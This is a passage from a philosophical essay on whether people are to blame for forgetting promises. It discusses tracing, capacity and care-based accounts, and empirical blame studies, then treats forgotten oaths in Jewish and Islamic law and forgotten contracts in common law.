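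In *Responsibility for Forgetting*, Murray, Murray and colleagues told several hundred people versions of this story and asked how far Randy was to blame. Only a cake depends on his memory, but they point out that since 1998 an average of 37 children a year have died because their parents, through the same kind of lapse, forgot they were in a hot car. Even if forgetting did not cancel Randy's duty, and he broke it by driving past, whether his wife may blame him is a separate question.

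### Neither control nor awareness

Blame seems to require two things, which Bernecker calls the control condition and the awareness condition. A person is morally responsible for an act or omission only if she could have done otherwise. She must also be aware of what she is doing "under the appropriate description" and believe that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this phrase with John, who presses what he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John knew that he was pressing a button, but not that he was starting a treadmill. Similarly, Randy knew that he was driving home, but not that he was driving past the shop where he had promised to stop.

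Randy seems to have lacked control too. He could have turned the steering wheel, but he could not have decided to remember the errand, because he would have needed to have it in mind already. *Vigilance and Control*, by Murray and Vargas, discusses a similar lapse and finds no decision, intention, desire or judgment that explains it. Yet most of us would expect Randy's wife to be annoyed with him, and would not think she was confused.

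Perhaps Randy did know about the promise in a sense, since he would have said so at once if anyone had asked him. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which a person has consciously in mind. Some of them think that a dispositional belief is enough for blame. If a babysitter forgot about a child's allergy and gave him the wrong food, we would blame her even though she wasn't thinking about the allergy at the time. If blame required an occurrent belief, people could also escape it by avoiding thinking about what they were doing.

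Zimmerman replies that a belief can make a person culpable only if it plays a part in her reasons for acting, and that a belief she isn't thinking of plays no part. The second claim seems too strong. Someone who goes to the park for a break from work may go partly because her friends often meet there, without thinking about them as she sets out. But the example doesn't help much with Randy, because her belief about her friends influenced what she did, whereas his belief about the promise didn't influence his drive home, or he would have stopped.

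### An earlier fault

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but we still blame him for the crash because he was sober when he chose to drink. This is called tracing, which means explaining blame for an unwitting failure by an earlier, knowing fault that led to it. The philosopher Holly Smith called the earlier fault a "benighting act", an act or omission by which a person impairs her knowledge or fails to improve it, and so later does wrong without realising it.

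Tracing works best when someone forgets on purpose, as Ruth did when she hid Daniel's book in the attic. Bernecker thinks people have more control over forgetting than they usually suppose. In experiments on "directed forgetting", researchers give two groups the same material to learn, then tell one group to forget it and the other to remember it. The group told to forget recalls less on a later test. In one experiment, that group recalled 11% fewer words from a list, and in another, about 24% fewer events from the participants' previous week. These effects are modest, but they followed a single instruction, and the researchers who ran the word-list experiment suspect that repeated efforts would have a stronger and more lasting effect.

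Bernecker also imagines a forgetting pill. Two people are accused of the same wrong and neither can remember it, one through no fault of his own and the other because he took the pill beforehand. Only the first can cite his memory loss in mitigation. The example concerns the memory of a past wrong, but we can adapt it to promises. If Ruth took a pill on Tuesday to forget her promise for Friday, she would know what she was doing when she took it, and on Friday she would be no more innocent than the drunk driver.

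Randy did nothing like this. At most, we could say he should have set an alarm or stuck a note to the steering wheel, and whether he should have depends on his record. Bernecker compares two men who forget their partners' birthdays, one for the first time and the other after many earlier lapses. The second man knows, or could know, that he tends to forget birthdays, so we can blame him for not setting up a reminder. If Randy has always been reliable, he had no reason to distrust his memory, and we can't trace his lapse to an earlier fault. His wife may still blame him. In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray points out that when a man forgets to buy milk because he is thinking about a paper he is writing, we find it appropriate to blame him without first looking for something he did wrong earlier in the day.

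Even when there was an earlier fault, it may be the wrong thing to blame someone for. In another of Bernecker's cases, Jill leaves her sleeping baby in the car while she collects her son from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A dispute with the school keeps her for hours, she forgets the baby, and the baby collapses from the heat. If we say she should have set an alarm, we are blaming her for relying on her memory, not for forgetting.

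Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a less demanding version of tracing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it can be enough that a person was aware of doing something that risked making her forget. Randy surely knows that a worrying phone call can make him forget an errand, but everyone knows this about themselves. If such general knowledge is enough, then anyone who relies on her memory for an errand is at fault for doing so, even if she remembers it.

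### The sceptics' regress

Gideon Rosen and Zimmerman accept that blame for ignorant wrongdoing must trace back to an earlier fault, and they argue that such a fault is very seldom there. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, sets out their argument in five steps:

1. A person is to blame for a wrong she does in ignorance only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is directly to blame only for what she directly controls.
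3. Nobody directly controls her own ignorance.
4. She can control it only indirectly, by taking precautions such as checking a fact or arranging a reminder.
5. People who neglect such precautions are usually unaware that they are neglecting them.

In Rosen's example, a surgeon orders the wrong type of blood because she did not double-check a patient's chart. If she forgot to check it, she was ignorant again, and we must look for an earlier precaution that she neglected. Perhaps she is forgetful and should have asked a colleague to remind her, but she may have forgotten that too. In Rosen's view, she is to blame only if at some point she failed to take a precaution while consciously believing that, all things considered, she ought to take it. Philosophers call this kind of acting against one's own judgment akrasia, and Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility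 is an akratic act."

So Randy is to blame only if, for example, he thought during his wife's call that he really ought to set an alarm and then didn't bother. Few people who forget an errand have done that. Rosen adds that we can rarely be sure someone has, because a person who seems to act against her judgment may have changed her mind at the last moment.

This argument excuses not only people who forget but also most people who do wrong knowingly in the ordinary sense, because they have usually persuaded themselves that what they are doing is acceptable on the whole. Many philosophers therefore suspect that one of the steps is false. Rudy rejects the third. He argues that a person directly controls whether she remembers something if she has the abilities needed to remember it and a fair opportunity to use them, even if she doesn't use them. He admits that he has no decisive argument against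 a sceptic who refuses to call this control. He thinks his notion is better because it lets us keep many of our ordinary judgments, but this will not persuade Rosen or Zimmerman, who are willing to give those judgments up.

Julie Tannenbaum's idea of "mere moral failure" offers a less drastic way to spare Randy blame. She thinks that some people fail to meet an obligation without having any bad attitude or other blameworthy trait. Such a person may owe reparation and ought to feel bad, but she has not acted wrongly and nobody should blame her. On this view, Randy might have to go out again and find another cake, but his wife would have no reason to be angry. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke objects that Tannenbaum looks only at the person who failed. He thinks that this person wronged the people whose claim she did not meet, and therefore did wrong.

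Elinor Mason suggests that someone who fails inadvertently can become blameworthy by taking responsibility afterwards, which she thinks people should do mainly in close relationships. This describes quite well what a good husband does when he comes home without the ingredients. But Mason also holds that he may decline to take responsibility and so avoid the blame. Clarke doubts that anyone can avoid blame by refusing to accept it. A husband who shrugged and said "these things happen" would seem to deserve more blame.

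### What a lapse reveals about the person

Angela Smith noted in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2006) that several philosophers had begun to question whether responsibility requires choice or voluntary control. If it does not, the sceptics' second step is false. Smith thinks that forgetting a friend's birthday sometimes shows that a person cares too little about the friend, and that when it does, the person is to blame for forgetting.

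Many people feel the same about forgotten birthdays. Bernecker observes that we expect people we matter to to remember us, and we take a forgotten birthday as evidence that we matter less than we thought. Someone who then sees no need to apologise also shows that he doesn't much mind how his behaviour affects his partner. If Randy never forgets a golf date but regularly forgets what his wife asks him to do, she has good reason to be hurt, and she doesn't have to work out when he should have set an alarm to justify it.

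But some lapses don't reveal a lack of care. The philosopher George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in the van on a hot day while she fetches her children from school, gets caught up in a long dispute there, and returns to find the dog unconscious. Bernecker asks us to suppose she loves the dog and has always looked after it well. To blame her on Smith's grounds, we would have to decide that she didn't love it, and our only reason for thinking so would be that we wanted to blame her.

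Other philosophers who base responsibility on what people care about accept that such a person is blameless. Chandra Sripada imagines a Mrs Smith who is playing cards when someone mentions the date. She still doesn't remember that it is her grandson's birthday, so she doesn't call him as she did in earlier years, and he is sad. Sripada thinks she is not responsible, because her forgetting does not express who she is. Gunnar Björnsson compares such lapses to failing to solve a mathematical puzzle, where you might be annoyed with yourself but guilt would be inappropriate.

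Clarke answers that the people in his own examples, such as a driver who misses a stop sign and kills someone, have done something worse than fail a maths quiz. This reply is weaker where the only harm is a missing cake. But Randy's wife left the shopping to him because he said he would do it, whereas nobody is relying on you to solve a puzzle. A devoted husband who forgets has still let her down, and it is hard to believe that his devotion makes her wrong to be annoyed.

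### An ability that he did not use

Randy can remember errands and usually does, and nothing made it impossible for him that day. Clarke, Sher, and Murray and Vargas think this can be enough to blame him, even if he loves his wife and did nothing wrong earlier. Clarke borrows Joseph Raz's term "domain of secure competence" for the range of things we can do without first having to assess our chances of success. Buying something on the way home is well within it for most adults. We treat our successes in this domain as our own, and Clarke argues that our failures there are our own too. Saying "I forgot" may show that we meant no harm, but he does not count it as an excuse.

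Murray and Vargas call this ability vigilance, the capacity to become consciously aware of considerations that matter for what one is doing. In their example, a man promises to buy bourbon on his way to the office and forgets. The brain can run a familiar journey largely by habit, while a slower control system stores plans and links them to cues. Seeing the liquor store should bring the plan to mind and interrupt the routine. When the man walks past because he is thinking about work, this system has failed to do something it can normally do.

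They contrast him with Faye, who is broke and walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but she never had any information about the prize. The man had the information he needed and failed to retain it. He also owed his friend some effort to remember it, because relationships and commitments create duties to pay attention. On this account, a promise to buy something obliges a person to keep the errand easy to recall, though not to think about it all day.

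Rudy thinks we may assume that a normal adult had the ability to remember and a fair chance to use it, unless we have evidence otherwise. That evidence might be that a disease has damaged the surgeon's memory, that she nearly always forgets the chart, or that she was exhausted at the end of a third consecutive twelve-hour shift.

Murray raises a difficulty for this kind of reasoning, although he defends a version of the view himself. When the man who forgot the milk says that he didn't realise, his wife may reply that he should have. But this seems to explain one failure by pointing to another, without showing what either has to do with him. Sher answers that the lapse came from the features that make someone the person she is. In his example, Alessandra forgot the dog because she is devoted to her children and anxious about conflict. Angela Smith and Neil Levy reply that a person can cause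 something without deserving blame for it.

Levy also objects that remembering happens to us, and that nobody can reasonably demand that a thought arrive in time if its arrival is partly a matter of chance. Other critics call such lapses mere "glitches". Clarke replies that we accept credit when our faculties work well, even if luck helped, so we can't disown them when they fail. But he accepts that a careful man who drops a valuable vase is not morally to blame, because the man meant to hold on to it and only his grip failed. Randy, by contrast, never formed the intention to turn into the car park, which Clarke would call a failure of reason. A critic can fairly ask why the missing thought was any more up to Randy than the failed grip was up to the careful man.

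The phrase "could have remembered" is also unclear. Sher takes it to mean that the person would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations, but there is no obvious rule for choosing that range. If we count all of Randy's drives home, he almost certainly could have remembered, but if we count only those on which he has just had alarming news about his job, perhaps he would nearly always forget.

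Despite these problems, this account explains Randy's case better than its rivals. It allows his wife to be annoyed with a loving and usually reliable husband without inventing a flaw in his character or a mistake earlier in the day. The objections are reasons to keep the blame mild, and milder still if the phone call was bad enough to make remembering difficult. The same goes for Ruth, who forgot Daniel's lift after four nights up with a sick child.

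### How people judge Randy

If blame depends on what someone cares about, people should judge Randy mainly by whether he cared about the task, whereas if it depends on his abilities, they should give more weight to anything that made remembering harder. Murray and colleagues tested this in three online studies. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, which varied how much Randy cared about the task and how stressful the distraction was. In the first study, the stressful call was about losing a promotion that he needed to pay his mortgage, and the other call brought good news about the promotion. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, his fault, his guilt and how far his wife (or, in the third study, his boss) could blame him.

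| Study | Participants | What Randy forgot | Effect of stress on blame | Effect of care on blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | The ingredients | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 399 | The ingredients, with clearer details about care and stress | 0.152 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 387 | A travel form for a work conference | 0.360 | 0.003 (not significant) |

Effects are given as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after setting aside the share associated with the other. People blamed Randy less when he was under stress and, in the first two studies, slightly less when he cared about the errand. They still held him somewhat responsible when he was under a lot of stress. The researchers suspect that stress made less difference in the first study because some participants thought he had brought his money troubles on himself.

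These results favour the capacity view, but less clearly than the table suggests. The largest effect of stress comes from the third study, where Randy had not promised anyone anything. In the first two, the researchers varied whether he cared about getting the ingredients. In the versions where he didn't care, he disliked the shop or thought a cake was unimportant. Angela Smith could reply that his wife wants to know whether he cares about *her*, which these stories leave open.

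In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues asked whether people blame a habitually forgetful person more than a conscientious one. In the first study, 240 participants read about Randy, who promised to bake a cake for a friend's birthday but burned it when his mind wandered. The story varied whether he was generally forgetful or conscientious, and whether he could easily have brought his mind back to the cake that day. When he could, the average blame was 5.26 out of 7 for a forgetful Randy and 4.93 for a conscientious one. When he could not, the averages were 3.84 and 3.55. Participants therefore blamed him considerably more when he had control at the time, but the small differences between the forgetful and the conscientious Randy were not statistically significant. A second study, with 255 participants and a story about a man who misses his bus stop and leaves a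 friend waiting, found the same pattern.

To find out why, the researchers ran two further studies, with 225 and 233 participants, in which they left out of the story how much control the man had that day and asked people to estimate it. People thought a forgetful man would have found it harder to stop his mind from wandering, and blamed him less for that reason. But among people who assumed the same degree of control, those who read about the forgetful man assigned more blame. The two effects (−0.45 and +0.63 in the statistical model for the cake story) roughly cancelled out. In a fifth study, with 149 people, participants thought the lapse revealed more about who the man is "deep down" if he was forgetful, which may explain why forgetfulness counts against him. The catch-22 in the paper's title is that people blame the forgetful for being forgetful, but also blame the conscientious because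 they expect better of them.

The evidence for the two opposing effects is weaker than the evidence that control matters. The researchers decided which participants read that Randy was in control, but in the later studies they relied on participants' own guesses about control, which may be correlated with other differences between people. Still, the results seem to conflict with Bernecker's claim that a man who has often forgotten birthdays is more to blame than a first offender. People might agree with Bernecker if the story mentioned that the forgetful man knew about his weakness and never wrote anything down.

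In these studies participants read that Randy had forgotten, whereas in real life the person who forgot usually says so, as an excuse. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) tested this excuse in seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants. In ordinary circumstances, participants gave more blame to people who attributed a failure to forgetting, because they tended to think that these people could and should have prevented it. The extra blame also affected judgments about compensation. Forgetting reduced blame when the failure seemed harder to prevent, either because the person had tried to remember or because she had a cognitive impairment.

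Both the capacity view and tracing can explain this result. "You could have prevented it" might mean that Randy could have remembered when he saw the shop, or that he could have set an alarm when his wife rang. The finding about effort suggests that people give at least some weight to precautions.

### Whether ordinary judgments are right

These experiments cannot settle whether Randy is to blame, because most people could be wrong about it. Matthew Talbert thinks they probably are. He suggests that because we care so much about how others regard us, we are quick to see disrespect where there was none, especially when we have been harmed and the cause is unclear. Clarke replies by citing Murray and colleagues, whose participants correctly reported that Randy cared about the errand when the story said so, and generally blamed him anyway. This is good evidence against Talbert's explanation,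 although participants could have understood that Randy cared about the cake and still suspected that he cared too little about his wife.

Levy thinks people can blame Randy without misreading his attitudes, because blame evolved to pick out people who would cheat in cooperative ventures, and an innocent lapse can trigger it by accident. Clarke answers that even if blame evolved for this purpose, nothing follows about whom we ought to blame now. That seems right, but it also means that facts about how people blame, whether they come from evolution or an online survey, cannot prove that the blame is justified.

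The experiments can still undermine a theory if its defenders claim that it fits common sense. Murray and colleagues point out that several care-based theorists claim this, and the results make that claim harder to defend. Rosen and Zimmerman don't make the claim, so the results are hardly a problem for them.

Ordinary judgments may carry more weight for promises than for other duties. If promising is a practice with rules, as Rawls thought, the way people respond to excuses is evidence of those rules. Someone who gives her word among people who regard forgetting as preventable can expect them to hold her to that standard. One could still argue that the standard is unfair, for instance because almost any lapse looks preventable in hindsight.

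### Guarding against one's own forgetting

Both the sceptics and their opponents give a promisor reason to take precautions. Bernecker mentions writing notes, keeping a calendar, getting enough sleep, and thinking about the matter from time to time, since information we seldom recall becomes harder to retrieve. Murray and Vargas add that people can tie a plan to a cue that will turn up at the right moment. Randy could have put his wife's shopping list on the dashboard.

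How much a promisor must do to remember depends on what would happen if she forgot. Bernecker thinks she must check two or three times when a life is at stake, which would be absurd for a birthday card. He expects more effort from a partner than from a distant relative, and more from someone who knows her memory is poor. Murray makes a similar point about driving, which requires closer attention on a crowded city street at night than on an empty road in Wyoming. A person with a reliable memory may not need a reminder for a small errand. But a worrying phone call just before the drive home gives her a new reason to set one, provided she thinks of it.

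That proviso brings back the sceptics' regress, since a person can forget to set a reminder. The best time to set one is therefore while making the promise, when the promisor certainly has it in mind. If she thinks at that moment that she ought to write it down and doesn't bother, even Rosen and Zimmerman can blame her for what follows. If she writes it down but the note doesn't remind her, she has a much better excuse. Murray and colleagues leave open whether people would blame someone less if her phone failed to deliver a reminder she had set, but Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding about effort suggests they would.

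Rudy's surgeon could ask a colleague to remind her about the chart. A promisor can often ask the promisee, who has the strongest interest in the result. If Randy knows that he is very bad at remembering errands, he should tell his wife when she rings. She can then call him again as he leaves work, or decide to go to the shop herself. Without the warning, she will reasonably assume that he will remember and make no other arrangements. The warning does not release him from his promise, nor does it by itself make her responsible for reminding him. But if she agrees to ring at five and forgets too, she can hardly put all the blame on him.

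## Forgotten oaths and contracts in Jewish, Islamic and common law

Judges and religious jurists need rules that apply to everyone who forgets. Under Jewish law, Islamic law and the common law of England and the United States, someone who forgets an oath or contract may have to bring a sacrifice, feed ten poor people, pay damages or do nothing at all. Where jurists make people atone or pay damages for what they forgot to do, they seem to assume that the duty still existed.

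The Jewish and Islamic rules concern oaths. Someone who swears not to eat a certain loaf makes a commitment before God, and no other person may be relying on her to keep it. *An Ascetic Vow and an Unseemly Oath* (2009) notes that the Bible and the Quran both command people to keep their oaths and provide ways to atone when they cannot. So the religious jurists mostly ask how the swearer can put things right with God, while a judge in a contract case has to decide who bears a loss.

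### An oath "hidden" from the person who swore it

Leviticus 5:4-6 covers a person who swears to do something, has the oath "hidden" from him, and later learns of it. He must confess that he sinned and bring an offering, which costs less if he is poor. The Talmud discusses who must bring this offering in Shevuot 26a-b, translated in Hadran's *Shevuot 26*. The discussion draws on a baraita, an early rabbinic teaching from outside the Mishnah, which interprets the verse almost word by word. The words "a man with an oath" exclude anyone who broke his oath because of circumstances beyond his control. "And it is hidden" excludes anyone who broke his oath on purpose. "From him" means that a person who forgot his oath and then broke it must bring the offering.

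Someone who deliberately breaks an oath brings no offering because he does not deserve to atone in this way. My Jewish Learning's *Shevuot 26* adds that he receives lashes instead. So being exempt from the offering doesn't show that a person had no duty to keep his oath.

The Talmud's example of circumstances beyond a person's control is also about memory. Rav Kahana and Rav Asi disagreed about what their teacher, Rav, had said in a lesson, and each swore that his own version was right. When Rav confirmed one version, the other student asked whether he had sworn falsely. Rav told him, "Your heart compelled you." The student had been certain when he swore, so he was not liable. This differs from forgetting an oath about the future, because that person knew what he was committing himself to when he swore.

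Rava, a later rabbi, noticed that this leaves little room for an unwitting false oath about the past. If the swearer knows his oath is untrue, he is a deliberate offender, and if he doesn't know, he is a victim of circumstances. Rav Nahman's solution was the case of a man who knows that his oath is false and forbidden but doesn't know that he could owe an offering for it. Oaths about the future don't raise this difficulty, since a person can know about his oath on Monday and forget it by Friday.

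The offering fits the view that a person who forgets his oath still breaks it but is less to blame. He confesses a sin, which would make little sense if forgetting had cancelled the oath, but he escapes the lashes. The definition of a false oath in Maimonides's twelfth-century code of Jewish law points the same way. According to *The Book of Utterances*, the part of the code on oaths, anyone who swears not to eat and then eats has sworn falsely. Whether he remembered the oath affects only the consequences he faces.

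### Wheat bread and barley bread

The baraita adds that a person must bring the offering if he was unaware of his oath, but not if he was unaware of its object, the thing he swore about. The rabbis in the Land of Israel laughed at this distinction. They could see how someone might forget an oath but remember its object, as when he swears not to eat wheat bread and later thinks he swore that he *would* eat it. But they couldn't see how he could forget the object and still remember the oath. If he swore off wheat bread and thinks he swore off barley bread, he has misremembered the oath itself. Rabbi Elazar concluded that the two kinds of unawareness are the same.

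Rav Yosef found a case that seems to separate being unaware of an oath from being unaware of the object it forbids. A man who has sworn off wheat bread, and remembers his oath, reaches into a basket for barley bread. He takes out wheat bread by mistake and eats it. Abaye replied that this man is unaware of his oath after all, because he thinks it allows him to eat what is in his hand. Rav Yosef could answer that the man would put the bread down as soon as he learned it was wheat, so he is mistaken about the bread rather than the oath.

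Rava then asked about someone who has forgotten his oath and also doesn't know what kind of bread he is eating. Rav Ashi suggested finding out which reminder would make him stop. If he stops on hearing about the oath, he owes the offering, and if he stops on hearing what kind of bread it is, he doesn't. Ravina objected that either reminder works only because of the other fact. Being told "that's wheat" stops a man only if it brings to mind an oath about wheat. The discussion ends there. Rav Ashi and Ravina both assume that a person who remembers his oath halfway through a loaf will stop eating, so forgetting the oath has not ended it.

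Maimonides gives firmer rulings. In *Shvuot Chapter 3*, a man who swore not to eat wheat bread owes the offering if he comes to think he swore to eat it, and eats it. He owes nothing if he remembers the oath but thinks the bread is barley. He also owes nothing if he makes both mistakes at once.

Two mistakes leave a person better off than one, possibly because correcting either mistake alone would not have stopped him. If he learned what he had sworn, he would still think the bread was barley and eat it, and if he learned that it was wheat, he would think his oath required him to eat it. His false memory of the oath therefore does not by itself explain why he broke it.

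Maimonides' treatment of complete forgetting is harder to understand. Two paragraphs before the man with the false memory, he lists someone who swore not to eat, forgot and ate among those who are *not* liable. Yet the baraita requires an offering precisely because someone forgot his oath, and My Jewish Learning applies it to a person who forgets that he ever swore off wheat bread. Perhaps Maimonides thought that someone who forgets everything about his oath has forgotten both the oath and its object, and so is exempt under the rule about double mistakes. But he doesn't say so, and his own example of a double mistake is different.

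The Hebrew text describes the man who mistakes wheat for barley only as compelled and exempt. The English translation beside it on Sefaria says he "transgressed due to forces beyond his control", adding the word "transgressed" and making this sound like an excused breach. Even without that word, the comparison with compulsion favours the view that the breach is excused over the view that the oath is cancelled. In Maimonides' standard case of compulsion, a person takes an oath and is then forcibly prevented from keeping it, and whoever prevented him had no power to release him from it.

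### Someone who would have eaten the bread anyway

Ravina also asked about a man who swears not to eat a certain loaf and then suffers because he can't have it. Rava said he could eat it if his life were in danger. But suppose he is only hungry, forgets the oath and eats the loaf, and would have eaten it even if he had remembered. Rava answered that this man brings no offering, citing another early teaching that a person brings one for an unwitting sin only if knowing would have stopped him.

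The eleventh-century commentator Rashi understood the case this way, and his reading suggests a test for any plea of forgetting: would the person have acted differently if they had remembered? Suppose Ruth forgot her promise to drive Daniel to the station but would have stayed in bed even if she had remembered. She is telling the truth when she says "I forgot", but her forgetting made no difference to what she did and hardly excuses it.

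Dafyomi.co.il's *One Who Forgot the Shevu'ah or the Object* explains that the Tosafot, a collection of medieval glosses on the Talmud, read the case differently. They object that if the man would have eaten anyway, Ravina had no need to mention his suffering. On their reading, he suffers because he can't forget the oath. He would never break it knowingly, so he wishes he could forget it. In one version of the gloss, he does forget, and eats. He brings no offering, because a person who wanted to forget does not count as properly unwitting. This is close to Ruth's trick with the book in the attic, though the man only wished to forget and Ruth took steps to do so. The gloss seems to put him nearer to someone who breaks an oath deliberately than to someone whose memory failed.

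In Maimonides' reading, the man remembered his oath but wrongly believed that his discomfort allowed him to eat. He brings no offering because he was only corrected about the law and didn't discover a fact he had forgotten. All three readings exempt him from the sacrifice, and none implies that his oath had lapsed.

### A can of soda in December

Someone who was putting on weight swore by God not to drink soda during December. The dieter forgot the oath, bought a can at a deli while at work and drank it, and remembered more than a day later. Muslims who break an oath must normally make an expiation, or *kaffara*, by feeding or clothing ten poor people or freeing a slave, or by fasting for three days if they can't do any of these. The dieter asked whether this was now due.

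Islamic schools of law disagree about whether a person who breaks an oath forgetfully owes expiation (*kaffara*). Dingle's *Kaffara for Broken Oath If Genuinely Forgotten* says that the Shafi'i school does not require it. The Hanafi school does. Rabbani explains in *If Two Oaths Are Broken, One Accidentally, One in Forgetfulness* that for Hanafi scholars the act itself counts, whether or not the person remembered the oath, so someone who breaks one oath by accident and another through forgetting must perform two expiations.

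Dingle relies on a saying of the Prophet, that God has forgiven his community their mistakes and what they do through forgetfulness or under force. IslamWeb's *Ruling on breaking an oath forgetfully* (2014) adds two verses of the Quran that scholars cite for the same view. Under verse 33:5, people are to blame for what their hearts intended and not for their errors. Verse 2:286 is a prayer, "do not impose blame upon us if we have forgotten or erred". According to a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds), God replied that he had granted it.

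Rabbani cites Qur'an 5:89, which sets out the expiation and makes no exception for forgetting. He also cites the jurist Mawsuli, who held that anyone who does what he swore not to do has broken his oath, whether he acts willingly, under pressure or forgetfully. IslamWeb explains that, on this view, the swearer acted intentionally and was unaware only of the oath. The dieter, for example, meant to buy a soda and drink it.

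Much of the dispute is about what expiation is for. Scholars who excuse the forgetful argue that expiation removes sin, and that there is no sin here to remove. But Rabbani quotes another saying of the Prophet, that a person who swears an oath and then sees something better should do the better thing and expiate for the oath. That person has acted well and still owes expiation, so it can't be only a remedy for sin. The Shafi'i side can reply that this person chose to break the oath and the dieter did not. IslamQA holds that people owe expiation only if they broke the oath by choice and while remembering it. It therefore finds that a woman who swore to keep a secret, and disclosed it because she forgot, owes none.

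The ninth-century scholar al-Bukhari gave a chapter of his hadith collection to people who act against an oath through forgetfulness. Amrayn's *If someone does something against his oath due to forgetfulness* reproduces it. Some of the reports excuse the mistake. A person who eats by mistake while fasting should carry on with the fast, and the Prophet told pilgrims who had performed the rites in the wrong order that there was no harm in it. In other reports, the person has to make up for the mistake, although nobody is accused of bad faith. A man who prayed badly had to pray again, and a family who slaughtered their festival animal too early had to slaughter another. The Prophet himself once left out part of a prayer and made up for it with two extra prostrations.

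Only one report in the chapter describes something close to a forgotten promise. In the Quran, Moses asks to follow a wise man, who agrees on condition that Moses does not question what he does. When the wise man damages a boat, Moses protests at once. The wise man reminds him of the condition, and Moses pleads to be excused, saying, "Call me not to account for what I forget." They continue on the same terms, and the wise man reproaches Moses when he breaks them again, so the first lapse had not ended the agreement.

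### Excused, or never broken?

The texts about forgiveness suggest that there is a breach for God to excuse, but many jurists hold that the forgetful person has broken nothing. IslamWeb's *Whoever forgets the oath has not broken it* (2014) quotes the Shafi'i scholar Zakariyya al-Ansari in support of this view. It responds to a woman who had sworn never to marry a man who jokingly asked her mother for her hand. Six years later she was married, and neither she nor her husband could remember whether he was that man. According to the ruling, she need do nothing, whether she had forgotten the oath or failed to recognise him. Al-Ansari thus treats alike two kinds of ignorance that the baraita on wheat and barley separates.

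An act that doesn't break an oath leaves the oath in place. IslamWeb's *Breaking vow by mistake does not require expiation* (2016), which concerns a vow but applies the rules for oaths, reports that most scholars require no expiation from someone who forgets and does what they swore not to do. It adds that someone who does the same thing again while remembering must expiate. Forgetting therefore doesn't cancel the commitment the way release cancels a promise. Either the duty is suspended until the person remembers, or it was only ever a duty not to do the thing knowingly.

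The Hanafi rule has the opposite effect. A fourteen-year-old who had sworn to memorise ten verses of the Quran every day, and had mostly forgotten to, asked whether the oath still held after expiation. Weltch, in *Is an Oath Deemed Null and Void If It Is Broken Once?*, answered that it did not, because breaking an oath ends it. For the dieter, this makes the stricter school more lenient for the rest of the month. A Hanafi who has drunk one can must expiate but may then drink soda freely, while a Shafi'i owes nothing for the first can but must not knowingly open a second.

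According to an encyclopedia of Islamic law that IslamWeb quotes, most scholars do not extend the lenient rule to oaths of divorce or of freeing a slave. On their view, if a man swears that his wife will be divorced if he does a certain thing, and he then does it forgetfully, the divorce takes effect. One likely reason is that another person's legal position depends on the oath. Others, including al-Ansari and the modern scholar Ibn Uthaymin, reject this exception. Ibn Uthaymin argues that breaking an oath implies sin, which requires knowledge and will, but the saying about doing the better thing seems to be a counterexample.

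### Forgetting a contract

Ruth's promise to drive Daniel to the station is not a contract, because he gave her nothing in return and neither of them meant to create legal rights. It would be a contract if she ran a taxi firm and he had booked her for twenty pounds. If she then forgot to collect him and he had to pay another driver thirty-five pounds, he could claim the extra fifteen from her. His claim would be the same if she had overslept or taken a better fare.

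Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on fault. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American contract law, states that "contract liability is strict liability." The idea goes back at least to *Paradine v Jane* (1647), in which an English court made a tenant pay rent for land that an army had driven him from during the Civil War. The judges reasoned that he could have protected himself by including a term in the contract to cover such an event.

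This reasoning applies more strongly to forgetting, which is much easier to foresee than an invading army. Ruth can keep a diary of her bookings, but Daniel can't check what she remembers, and he agreed to pay for a lift, not for her best efforts to remember one. An excuse of forgetting would also be easy to invent and hard to disprove.

Some events do end a contract. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts for which the claimants had hired it. Neither side was at fault, and the court discharged them both because performance had become impossible. Forgetting doesn't make performance impossible in this sense, since Ruth could still have driven her car. Losing mental capacity after making a contract raises separate questions. Some contracts, such as those with doctors and solicitors, usually promise only reasonable care, but a solicitor who forgets a court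 deadline has seldom met even that standard.

Strict liability seems to support the view that a contractual duty survives forgetting. One possible objection comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described the duty to keep a contract in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. If he was right, a court that orders Ruth to pay fifteen pounds hasn't decided whether she still had to drive. But courts sometimes order people to do what they agreed to do, typically when they have agreed to sell land, and a seller couldn't resist such an order on the ground that they had forgotten signing the contract. It is also hard to explain why Ruth should cover the cost of the other taxi unless Daniel was entitled to hers.

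### A lapsed policy and a late renewal

Courts do consider forgetting in other disputes. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), a man died with one of his life insurance premiums unpaid, so the policy had lapsed. The insurance company's directors learned of this, and one wrote "lapsed" on the policy. Some months later the widow claimed on it, and the directors, who said they had forgotten the lapse, paid her. The company sued to recover the money.

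At the trial, Lord Abinger took the view that directors who once knew a fact must be treated as still knowing it. Before the full Court of Exchequer, he accepted that this was too broad. The relevant knowledge was what the directors had in mind when they paid. If they had really forgotten, the company could recover the money "however careless" they had been, but not if they had decided to pay whether or not the policy was good. The court ordered a new trial to decide which had happened. Baron Rolfe, another of the judges, stressed that the company would not have paid if it had known the fact, a point much like Rava's test for the hungry man and his loaf.

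The directors, however, had forgotten a fact, not a promise. Because the policy had lapsed, the company had no duty to pay, and the widow had no right to the money it had paid her by mistake. If the policy had been in force, she would have won even if the directors had forgotten to pay.

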